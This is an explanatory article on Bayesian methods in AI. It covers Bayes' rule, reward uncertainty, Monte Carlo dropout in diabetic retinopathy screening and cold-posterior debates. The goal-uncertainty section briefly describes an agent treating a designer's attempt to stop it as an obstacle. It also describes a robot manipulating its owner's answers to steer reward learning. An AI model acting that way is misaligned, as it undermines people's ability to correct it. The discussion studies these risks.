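# Bayesian Approaches to Artificial Intelligence: Uncertainty About Facts, Goals and Values

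## Probability as a measure of belief, and how it entered AI

Bayesian artificial intelligence is an approach to building machines that represent their uncertainty as probabilities. Such a machine assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. The hypotheses may concern facts, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, or goals, such as whether the owner of a household robot wants the papers on a desk kept or thrown away. Engineers have applied the method to facts since the 1980s. Applying it to goals is a newer idea, which the writer Brian Christian brought to a wide readership in the last chapter of *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book on how researchers try to make machine-learning systems do what people want.

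### Bayes' rule

Suppose 1% of the people who come for a screening test have a disease. The test catches 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, work through these figures for breast cancer screening by counting people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 89 test positive as well. That makes 98 positive tests, and only 9 of the 98 women have cancer, or about 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in symbols:

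P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis (this woman has cancer), E is the evidence (a positive test), and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) = 0.01 is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) = 0.9 is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0981 is the overall probability of a positive test, from sick and healthy women together. The result, P(H | E) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%, is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence.

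Most people guess far too high, because they take the 90% and forget how rare the disease is. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students two puzzles of this type. About a third solved the one stated in percentages, while 68% solved the one stated in counts. After an hour of training, these figures rose to 64% and 89%.

The posterior from one test serves as the prior for the next. A positive result is ten times as likely in a woman with cancer as in one without it (90% against 9%), so each positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by ten. The first raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, and the second raises them to 100:99, a probability of just over 50%. This holds only if the two tests err independently. If a harmless cyst caused the first false positive, it will probably cause a second, and the calculation will then overstate the evidence.

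### From a probability to a decision

A doctor can decide whether to treat a patient, do nothing or order a test by combining the probability of cancer with the harm each choice could do. Suppose the probability is 9.2%, treatment does 10 units of harm whether or not the patient has cancer, untreated cancer does 80, and a biopsy, which settles the question, does 2. Treating at once then does 10 units of harm, and doing nothing does 0.092 × 80, or about 7.4, on average. Ordering the biopsy and treating only if it finds cancer is the best choice, because it does an average of 2 + 0.092 × 10, or about 2.9. With the same harms, doing nothing is best when the probability of cancer is below about 3%, and treating at once is best when it is above 80%.

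In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) use this calculation to measure uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. Without the biopsy, the doctor's uncertainty is 7.3 units. If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, this measure equals the variance, the usual statistical measure of spread. They also stress that a choice can be optimal by the decision-maker's own beliefs and still go badly, because those beliefs may not match the world.

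### From Bayes to Bayesian neural networks

Thomas Bayes, an English minister, worked out a special case of the rule in an essay that his friend Richard Price published in 1763, after Bayes's death. Pierre-Simon Laplace reached it independently in 1774. Over the following decades, he gave the rule its general form and used it on problems in astronomy and population statistics.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in 1926 that the strength of a person's belief can be measured by the bets they would accept. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance should pay up to 30 pence for a ticket worth a pound if it rains. Ramsey observed that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the early 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain rules of consistency chooses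 as if they had assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and a value to every outcome, and picked the action with the highest average value.

Early AI mostly did without probability. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes that the field began to grapple with uncertainty in the 1980s, and that some expert systems (programs made of hand-written rules) used improvised arithmetic for it. He credits the success of probability theory largely to Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl and others developed. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. For 30 yes-or-no variables, a full table of probabilities has more than a billion entries, but a network needs at most 240 numbers if each variable depends directly on no more than three others.

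Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the examples about as well and give different answers on new inputs. In the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal developed Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. MacKay approximated the posterior with a bell-shaped curve around the best-fitting weights, while Neal used simulation to draw many sample settings from it. In both methods, the prediction is an average over many networks, and the spread among them shows how much uncertainty remains after training on the examples. Both methods required heavy computation for the small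 networks of the time, and exact versions are infeasible for networks with billions of weights.

### Ignorance, chance and wrong models

Two predictions of 50% can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin drawn blindly from a bag that holds one two-headed and one two-tailed coin. Tossing the fair coin a thousand times doesn't help predict the next toss, because the uncertainty comes from randomness in the toss itself. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. With the coin from the bag, one toss is enough to predict every later toss. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and that more data or a better model could reduce it.

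Researchers usually measure the epistemic part using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. They subtract the entropy that would remain, on average, if the true hypothesis were known from the entropy of the overall prediction. This gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the coin from the bag and 1 − 1 = 0 for the fair coin.

More training data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a single hidden coin flip fixes the answer to every question at location B, while all the training data come from location A, where each answer is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden one. Even a million examples from A would leave the full bit of uncertainty about B, which one example from B would remove. The measure counts this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, although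 it fails the textbook test that more training data should reduce it. A hospital whose scans all come from adults may be in much the same position with its first child patient. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes another dispute, about models that are too simple. For example, a straight line cannot fit a curve however many points one collects. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it from that class of model, while others disagree because a better class of model would remove it.

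Calibration is a separate property: a forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is a useful but weak check on stated probabilities. In the screening example, a clinic that told every person their chance was 1% would be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone.

The most dangerous failure is misspecification, in which none of the hypotheses the model can represent is true. Suppose a program considers only two possibilities, that a coin lands heads 30% of the time or that it lands heads 70% of the time, and starts at even odds. The coin actually lands heads 55% of the time, and 100 tosses produce 55 heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same amount, so having ten more heads than tails multiplies them by about 4,800. The program ends up assigning a probability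 of 99.98% to the 70% hypothesis. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other and does not show that all of them are poor.

### Why doubt about a goal can change nothing

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. A reward function scores outcomes or actions, and designers build the agent to score as high as it can. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people write the reward function and the machine treats it as given. Being unsure of its reward function does not necessarily make a machine more careful.

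In the earlier example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that the owner wants a clear desk and 0.3 to the hypothesis that the owner still needs the papers.

| Action | Reward if the owner wants a clear desk (0.7) | Reward if the owner needs the papers (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers out | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward for throwing the papers out is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so a robot that maximises expected reward throws them out, despite a 30% chance that the reward is −20. A robot with no doubts, whose designer wrote "+1 for throwing papers out, 0 for leaving them", would do the same. Someone watching the two robots couldn't tell which one had doubts, or whether 0.7 and 0.3 were probabilities or just the weights in a compromise.

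Ramachandran and Amir (2007) prove this for agents that act over many steps in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all situations, of the reward in each situation times how often the policy leads there, with later visits counting for less. The visits depend on the policy and on how the world works, not on which reward function is true. Averaging over reward functions therefore changes only the rewards, so the best policy under uncertainty is the best policy for the mean reward. The probabilities still affect the result. At 0.6 and 0.4, the average for throwing the papers out would be −2, and the robot would leave them, as would a robot with a fixed reward of −2.

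Russell points out that the equivalence fails when the agent can learn more. Suppose the robot can ask the owner, losing 1 point for the interruption. If the answer is reliable, the robot throws the papers out when the owner wants that and leaves them otherwise, for an average of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = +6. The robot with the fixed reward of +1 would only lose a point by asking, since no answer could change its score for either action. Uncertainty matters here because the robot can fit its action to the answer. The same condition underlies the off-switch game, an argument that a machine unsure of its goal has reason to let a person shut it down.

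The robot also loses its incentive to ask once it is more than 95% sure that the owner wants a clear desk. The small remaining risk to the papers is then outweighed by the bother of interrupting the owner, so the robot throws them out without asking. If its confidence rests on a misspecified model, nobody gets a chance to correct it.

Risk aversion also breaks the equivalence. A robot that judges each action by its worst case compares −20 with 0 and leaves the papers alone, even when it has no prospect of learning anything. Less extreme rules subtract a penalty for the spread of possible rewards. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) gives an equation for that spread when the agent acts over many steps and does not know the reward function. The designer has to build in this kind of caution and decide how large the penalty should be.

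### One calculus for facts and goals

Russell finds it odd that AI researchers in the 1980s accepted uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions but kept assuming perfect knowledge of the objective. Some of the problems they worked on, such as recommending medical treatment, plainly involved the preferences of patients, families, doctors and insurers, which no program could know in advance.

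The mathematics is the same. Suppose the robot sees the owner take a page from the pile and put it in a drawer. It assumes that an owner who wanted a clear desk would do this with probability 0.1, and one who needed the papers with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the clear-desk hypothesis falls from 0.7 to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28, and the average reward for throwing the papers out falls from +1 to −11.6.

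The likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.6 are hard to justify. A laboratory can check a medical test's error rates against patients whose true condition was later established, but nobody can look up what the owner really wanted, so these likelihoods rest on an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. In Russell's example, a machine that assumes chess players are perfectly rational, and watches one make the losing move, might well conclude that this player preferred to lose. The same problem appears when sources of evidence conflict. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, note that one normally combines two pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. They argue that when the assumptions behind one of those likelihoods are wrong, the agent should fall back on a broader range of possible reward functions.

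An agent that is learning about goals also has a stake in what it learns. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* deals with a related risk, that an agent will steer the learning process towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. A badly designed robot might ask the owner, "You'd like a nice clear desk, wouldn't you?", and collect its 10 points when the owner inevitably says yes. A robot that applied Bayes' rule with correct likelihoods would gain nothing by this trick, because an owner of either sort would say yes, so the answer is no evidence and the probability stays at 0.7. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* similarly proposes that the agent should learn its reward function only by learning facts about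 its environment.

Progress on one problem may not help with the other. A robot may read every page on a desk correctly but misjudge what its owner wants done with them, or it may have exactly the right goals but mistake a contract for scrap.

### The last chapter of *The Alignment Problem*

In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian explained that an ordinary agent cannot represent the possibility that its reward function is wrong, so it treats a designer's attempt to stop it as an obstacle to earning reward. Drawing on Russell and others, he proposed leaving the reward function "ajar", so that the agent treats a person's objection as information about what it should be doing.

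Christian's main example for doubt about facts is dropout, a training technique that Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani turned into a way to measure a neural network's uncertainty with little computation. Christian connects it with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The woman was walking a bicycle across the road, and the car's software, which had separate categories for cyclists and pedestrians, switched between the two many times a second and recomputed her path from scratch each time. Christian says most human drivers would have braked because they were confused. As far as Christian understood, the car's training examples also contained no jaywalkers, so this was also a case of misspecification.

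On uncertainty about goals, Christian presents inverse reward design, in which a machine treats even an explicitly written reward function only as evidence of what the designer wanted, and the argument that a machine uncertain about its goals will accept being switched off. Christian also notes that a machine that always obeyed would sometimes do harm, since a driver who bumps the autopilot button while reaching for a drink probably does not want the car to stop steering. But a machine that overrides people has to be right about when they are mistaken, and Christian calls the existing formal models of how behaviour relates to preferences "pretty rudimentary".

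The chapter also covers research on limiting a machine's impact. Christian's intuition is that one should be more certain before taking an action with larger effects, and medicine and law have similar rules about irreversible steps. Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and their collaborators at DeepMind tested such ideas in small simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent can push boxes around a warehouse but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there permanently. With a suitable penalty, the agent puts boxes in corners only when it has no other way to finish. Alex Turner's method checks whether an action would leave the agent able to achieve a handful of randomly chosen goals, and in these toy worlds this protects much of what people care about. Christian finds the results encouraging but thinks it far from obvious that they will scale to real settings.

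The averaging result helps to show when Christian's intuition holds. If the owner of the desk will never say anything more about the papers, a robot that only maximises expected reward has no particular reason to keep them. But if the owner is coming home tomorrow, a robot that throws them out tonight loses the chance to act on what the owner will say, and waiting is worth more than the single point it could collect now.

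## Dropout as a measure of a network's doubt: screening for eye disease

The Uber crash that Christian discusses happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in its report of November 2019. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The software then alternated between "other" and "vehicle" several times, and switched to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's table does not include "pedestrian" among the labels the software gave her, contrary to Christian's account.

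The software used the label to predict where an object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Because it started afresh each time the label changed, it could not detect that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's path, and the car did not slow down for her. The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the operator in the driving seat to take over, but she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car was still doing 39 mph when it hit the woman.

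A measure of uncertainty would not have fixed all of these problems. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Neither change requires Bayesian methods. Still, a label that keeps changing is a sign that the classifier cannot identify the object, and the software did not slow the car in response. To do that, it would have needed the classifier to output a measure of its uncertainty along with its label.

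### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often mistake the probabilities from a neural network that classifies images for the model's confidence. The network's last step, the softmax, produces these probabilities by converting its raw scores into numbers that add up to one. A network with one fixed setting of its weights draws one boundary between two classes and extends it into regions where it has seen no examples, so it can assign a class a probability of 1 for an input far from all the training data. A single softmax output does not reflect the other weight settings that fit the data equally well.

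To take those settings into account, a Bayesian neural network needs P(w | D), the posterior probability of a complete setting of the weights w given the training data D. The numerator in Bayes' rule, P(D | w) × P(w), is easy to compute for any one setting. The network is run on the training data to find the probability it gives to the correct labels, which is then multiplied by the setting's prior probability. The denominator, P(D), is the sum of that product over every possible setting. If each weight could take only ten values, a network with two weights would have 100 settings to add up, and a network with 2.5 million weights, which is small by current standards, would have 10 to the power of 2.5 million. The lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* add that the likelihoods in neural networks have no convenient mathematical form that would allow a formula to replace the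 sum.

Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. The engineer chooses a family of simple distributions over the weights and looks for the member of the family, q, that lies closest to the true posterior. A common family, called mean-field, gives every weight its own independent bell curve. The usual yardstick for closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over q of the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It might seem that nobody could measure the distance to a posterior they cannot compute, but a rearrangement of Bayes' rule gets round this:

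KL(q, posterior) = log P(D) − [average over q of log P(D | w) − KL(q, prior)]

P(D) does not depend on q, so making the bracket as large as possible makes the distance on the left as small as possible. The bracket contains nothing intractable. Its first term rewards distributions whose networks fit the data, and its second penalises distributions that stray far from the prior.

The chosen family limits how good the result can be. Independent bell curves cannot represent that two weights should be either both large or both small, or cover two separate clusters of good settings. The mean-field method also doubles the number of quantities to train, because each weight needs a centre and a width.

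### Leaving dropout on

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, a network's tendency to memorise its training examples. During training, the computer randomly switches off some of the network's units for each example, so no unit can depend too heavily on any other. After training, engineers normally leave all the units on.

Gal and Ghahramani, then both at Cambridge, showed that this familiar procedure was already a form of variational inference. Their q is the distribution produced by setting random columns of the trained weights to zero. The first term of the bracket becomes the ordinary training loss with dropout if one estimates it with a single random pattern of zeros per training example. The second term becomes, approximately, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which most engineers add anyway. Strictly speaking, Gal and Ghahramani approximate the posterior of a deep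 Gaussian process, a statistical model made of layers of random functions, and the network is an approximation of that model.

The practical consequence is that anyone with a network trained in this way can measure its doubt without retraining it. The method, known as Monte Carlo dropout, goes as follows:

1. Train the network with dropout and a penalty on large weights.
2. When a new image arrives, leave dropout on and run the image through the network, say, ten times, with a fresh random selection of units switched off each time.
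3. Average the ten outputs to get the prediction.
4. Measure how much the ten outputs differ, and use that as the measure of doubt.
5. If the doubt exceeds a threshold, pass the image to a person.

One of Gal and Ghahramani's demonstrations uses about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained a network on the earlier part of the record and had it predict a value far beyond the end. With dropout off, the network predicted an absurd value, with no sign that anything was wrong. The average prediction was still absurd when they turned dropout on, but the passes were spread widely around it. This spread can show that a prediction shouldn't be relied on, but it doesn't make the prediction better.

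The size of the spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses. A network with a rate of zero would give ten identical outputs for every image, however strange. Gal and Ghahramani's theory treats the rate as something to tune, but in practice people often pick a round number such as 0.2 or 0.5.

### Two images with the same average

Suppose the ten passes estimate the probability that a scan shows disease. For one scan, all ten give 0.7. For another, seven give 1 and three give 0. Both scans average 0.7, so someone who saw only the averages would treat them alike.

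Entropy can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, an even chance has an entropy of 0.69 nats. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) splits the entropy of the average prediction as in the earlier coin examples. The average entropy of the individual passes is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part.

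The average prediction is 0.7 for both scans, with an entropy of 0.61 nats. For the first scan, every version of the network predicts that about 70% of scans like it are diseased. Each pass therefore has an entropy of 0.61, as does the average prediction, so the epistemic part is zero. For the second scan, each pass gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the average entropy is zero and all 0.61 nats are epistemic, because they come from differences between the versions' predictions.

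Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. If five passes gave 0.9 and five gave 0.5, the average would again be 0.7 and the total uncertainty 0.61 nats, of which 0.51 would be aleatoric and 0.10 epistemic.

An engineer who wanted to improve the network would collect and label more scans like the second rather than the first. A clinic deciding which patients should see a doctor today has less reason to distinguish between the two kinds of doubt, because either can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Band and colleagues therefore refer patients according to the total doubt.

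### Referring the doubtful scans

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it is a leading cause of blindness in working-age people. Timely treatment can prevent vision loss, but someone has to examine a photograph of each patient's retina, and there are not enough specialists to do it. A program that handled the clear cases and referred the rest to specialists would save them much of their time.

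Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tested Monte Carlo dropout on this task in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They used photographs from a public competition, 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. A clinician had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). They trained one network to detect mild disease or worse and another to detect moderate disease or worse. For each test photograph, they used the average of the passes as the diagnosis and the standard deviation as the measure of doubt. The network correctly classified one photograph as healthy, with an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and wrongly classified another as diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

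They then ranked the photographs by the network's doubt, set aside the most doubtful ones, as if referring them to a doctor, and scored the network on the rest. For mild disease, accuracy rose from about 87% to at least 90% when they set aside a fifth of the photographs. Setting aside a random fifth left it at 87%. They also measured the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. With 30% of the photographs referred, the AUC rose from 0.889 to 0.918 for mild disease and from 0.927 to 0.956 for moderate disease. It also rose on 1,200 photographs from Messidor, a separate collection they had not used for training.

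Referral helped much less when Leibig and colleagues ranked photographs by how close a single ordinary softmax output was to 50%. For mild disease, it did worse than random referral until they had referred about 30% of the photographs.

The network's doubt also had some medical meaning. In 5–10% of the photographs labelled diseased, the patient's other eye was labelled healthy. A doctor would want to look at such a patient again. At one threshold, photographs of these patients made up nearly 20% of those referred and only about 8% of the rest, although the network saw one eye at a time.

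The results for unfamiliar images were weaker. Leibig and colleagues showed the networks 49,101 everyday photographs, none of them of a retina. The range of doubt for these overlapped heavily with the range for retinal photographs, because doubt was often high for retinal photographs too. Doubt can also be low for an irrelevant image if the image falls clearly on one side of the network's decision boundary. A separate program, trained to recognise the network's internal representations of retinal photographs, distinguished the everyday photographs much more clearly.

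### The Oxford benchmarks

After Gal moved to Oxford, his group turned this experiment into a public test for rival methods. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) used the same competition photographs and trained nine networks of about 2.5 million weights for each method.

One of the alternatives to dropout was the deep ensemble. An engineer trains the same network several times independently, from different random starting points, and averages the predictions. The trained networks have different weights, and they tend to agree on inputs like the training data and differ elsewhere. The engineer can split the entropy of their predictions in the same way as for dropout passes. The method needs hardly any tuning and no Bayesian theory, but training five networks takes five times as much computation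 as training one. An engineer can also make an ensemble of dropout networks and average over both sources of variation.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on the scans that remained after referral.

| Method | None referred | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3 | 85.0 | 88.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
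| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

When no scans were referred, the methods were almost equally accurate, so the differences in the last column come from how well each one identified its own likely mistakes. The ordinary network and the dropout network were the same trained network, run once with dropout off and 100 times with it on. The absolute figures are less impressive than they look, because only 19.2% of the test scans showed sight-threatening disease and a program that called every eye healthy would have scored 80.8%.

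Filos and colleagues also tested the networks on scans from India, taken from a different population with different cameras. Accuracy was lower, but referring half the scans still raised it from 78.6% to 84.1% for the dropout network and from 79.4% to 87.1% for the ensemble of dropout networks.

The larger benchmark by Band and colleagues, from Oxford and Google, gave more mixed results. They used a more modern network with about ten times as many weights. On American scans the results were better throughout, and referring half the scans raised the dropout network's accuracy from 90.9% to 97.4%. They also trained networks without any severe cases and tested them only on severe cases. The dropout network reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of these, while an ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. But when they tested the networks trained on American scans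 on scans from India, referral made most of them worse. The table shows the AUC.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
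| Mean-field variational inference | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 |

Before any scans were referred to a doctor, the networks looked better in India than in the United States, and essentially all of them met the British health service's standard for automated screening. A hospital that checked only these results would have approved them. But of the 30% of scans it was most confident about, the dropout network got about 12% wrong in India, compared with 2% in the United States. A clinic that referred only the doubtful cases to a doctor would have sent some sick patients home.

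Mean-field variational inference, the weakest method in the table on American scans, was the only one of the four that remained reliable on the Indian scans. No method was best in every test, and the smaller networks of 2019 had not shown the problem on scans from the same Indian collection. How a doubt measure behaves on new data seems to depend on details of the network that nobody would think to check.

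*Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* later reported a higher test accuracy, 97.68%, with Monte Carlo dropout. However, the study pooled the Indian scans with another collection, DDR, so the model was tested on familiar kinds of scan, and the result does not show how well it would work on scans from a new country.

### Checking the approximation against a near-exact answer

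When a doubt measure of this kind fails, the fault could lie in the approximation or in the Bayesian posterior it approximates. Finding out which requires computing the posterior accurately for a realistic network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), at New York University and Google, did this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using an enormous amount of computation.

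They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that draws sample settings of the weights from the posterior. Each possible setting is like a point in a landscape that is low where the posterior probability is high. The computer gives a particle a random push, follows it as it slides over the landscape, and takes its final position as the next sample, unless a check that corrects for numerical error rejects the move. The method only compares settings with each other, so it doesn't need P(D). If it runs for long enough, its samples follow the true posterior.

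The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network with 20 layers. For each sample, the computer followed the particle for 70,248 small steps, each requiring a pass through all 40,960 training photographs. The team spread the work over 512 of Google's specialised chips, ran three separate chains of samples and kept 240 from each. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Nobody can prove that such a run has explored the whole posterior, but about 91% of the predicted probabilities matched closely across the three chains, although some individual weights differed.

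The next table compares the near-exact sampler with methods that need less computation. "Agreement" is how often a method's top choice matched the sampler's. The sampler's figure compares one of its chains with the other two. The last column gives accuracy on test photographs that were blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
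|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 |

On clean photographs, Bayesian averaging over an accurate posterior improved predictions by six percentage points over a single network and also beat an ensemble of 50 networks. The deep ensemble, which many researchers regarded as the non-Bayesian alternative, came closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference did. Izmailov and colleagues explain that variational methods typically describe a single cluster of good settings, while separate training runs can reach several. The sampler in the last row, which needs less computation and uses a small batch of the data at each step, came about as close as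 the ensemble.

The main comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout, so it does not directly test the method used in the eye studies. It does show that a more Bayesian method is not always more useful, since the most accurate posterior gave the worst result in the table on damaged photographs.

### Dead pixels

Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, working with a second team, explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021). They begin with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight the network attaches to it has no effect on the prediction, and the training data carry no information about that weight. Under Bayes' rule, the weight's posterior therefore equals its prior, and each sampled network gives it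 a random value drawn from that prior.

This does no harm until a damaged image has light corners. The random weights then multiply nonzero values and feed noise into the rest of the network. Ordinary training happens to avoid this problem because the penalty on large weights pulls any weight that does not help with the training data towards zero. The corners therefore don't affect the finished network's output, whatever they contain.

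The same thing happens with any pattern that never varies in the training data, such as a fixed relation between neighbouring pixels. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the near-exact Bayesian network of the earlier study scored 44% and an ordinary network scored 69%. In the tests with handwritten digits, fog or a change in brightness lowered one Bayesian network's accuracy to chance level, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

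Ordinary training found a good setting of the weights, so the model was not misspecified as in the earlier coin example, but the posterior remained spread over many other settings that the data could not rule out. The lecture notes mentioned above prove that the Bayesian average is the best possible prediction, judged by the model's own probabilities, if the truth is among its hypotheses and the prior expresses what one believes. A prior that gives the corner pixels large random weights fails the second condition, because nobody believes that the corner of an image helps much in identifying the digit in the middle. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data do not vary, which made the networks more robust.

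The argument also suggests that, with dropout, the corners have no effect on any of the ten passes. The penalty on large weights pulls the unused weights to zero, and switching units on and off leaves them there. This protects the prediction, but it also means that the passes will agree on an image whose only unusual feature is in the corners, so the method will give no warning.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

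In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) had already given a separate reason to doubt the exact posterior. They sampled weights for an image classifier and for a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, raising the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T gives a "cold" one, which concentrates more sharply on the settings that fit best. The ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way, and cold ones predicted better. For images, the improvement appeared below T = 0.1 and lasted down to 0.0001.

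A cold posterior treats the evidence as stronger than it is. In a common variant, the temperature applies only to the likelihood, and T = 0.5 amounts to counting every training example twice. A doctor who counted one positive screening test as two would make the same mistake. As it stands, this has no Bayesian justification. Wenzel and colleagues found that many successful papers had quietly done something equivalent, in one case because of a programming mistake, and they knew of no paper that reported good results at T = 1. They asked what use a better approximation of the T = 1 posterior would be if that posterior was itself poor.

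The researchers suspected the sampler, the prior or the likelihood. Their checks suggested that the sampler was accurate, and on artificial data generated from the prior, T = 1 worked best, as theory requires. The problem therefore appeared to be a poor fit between the model and real data.

A year later, Izmailov and colleagues used the near-exact sampler to give a partial answer. On the film reviews, T = 1 did better than every other temperature they tried, and on the photographs it beat a deep ensemble. When they reran the image experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' code, the benefit of lowering the temperature disappeared once they turned off data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of the training photographs. The likelihood formula does not count the extra information in these copies, so lowering the temperature may partly correct for the undercount.

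Augmentation was only one cause. An earlier proposal was *data curation*. If the people who build a dataset throw out images with disputed labels, the remaining labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes, so each deserves more weight. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) produced the effect with curation alone, with augmentation alone and with a poor prior alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) then proved more generally that a cold posterior can help only if the ordinary one underfits, meaning it does not follow the training data closely enough. On this view, choosing the temperature is a legitimate way to correct a badly specified prior or likelihood.

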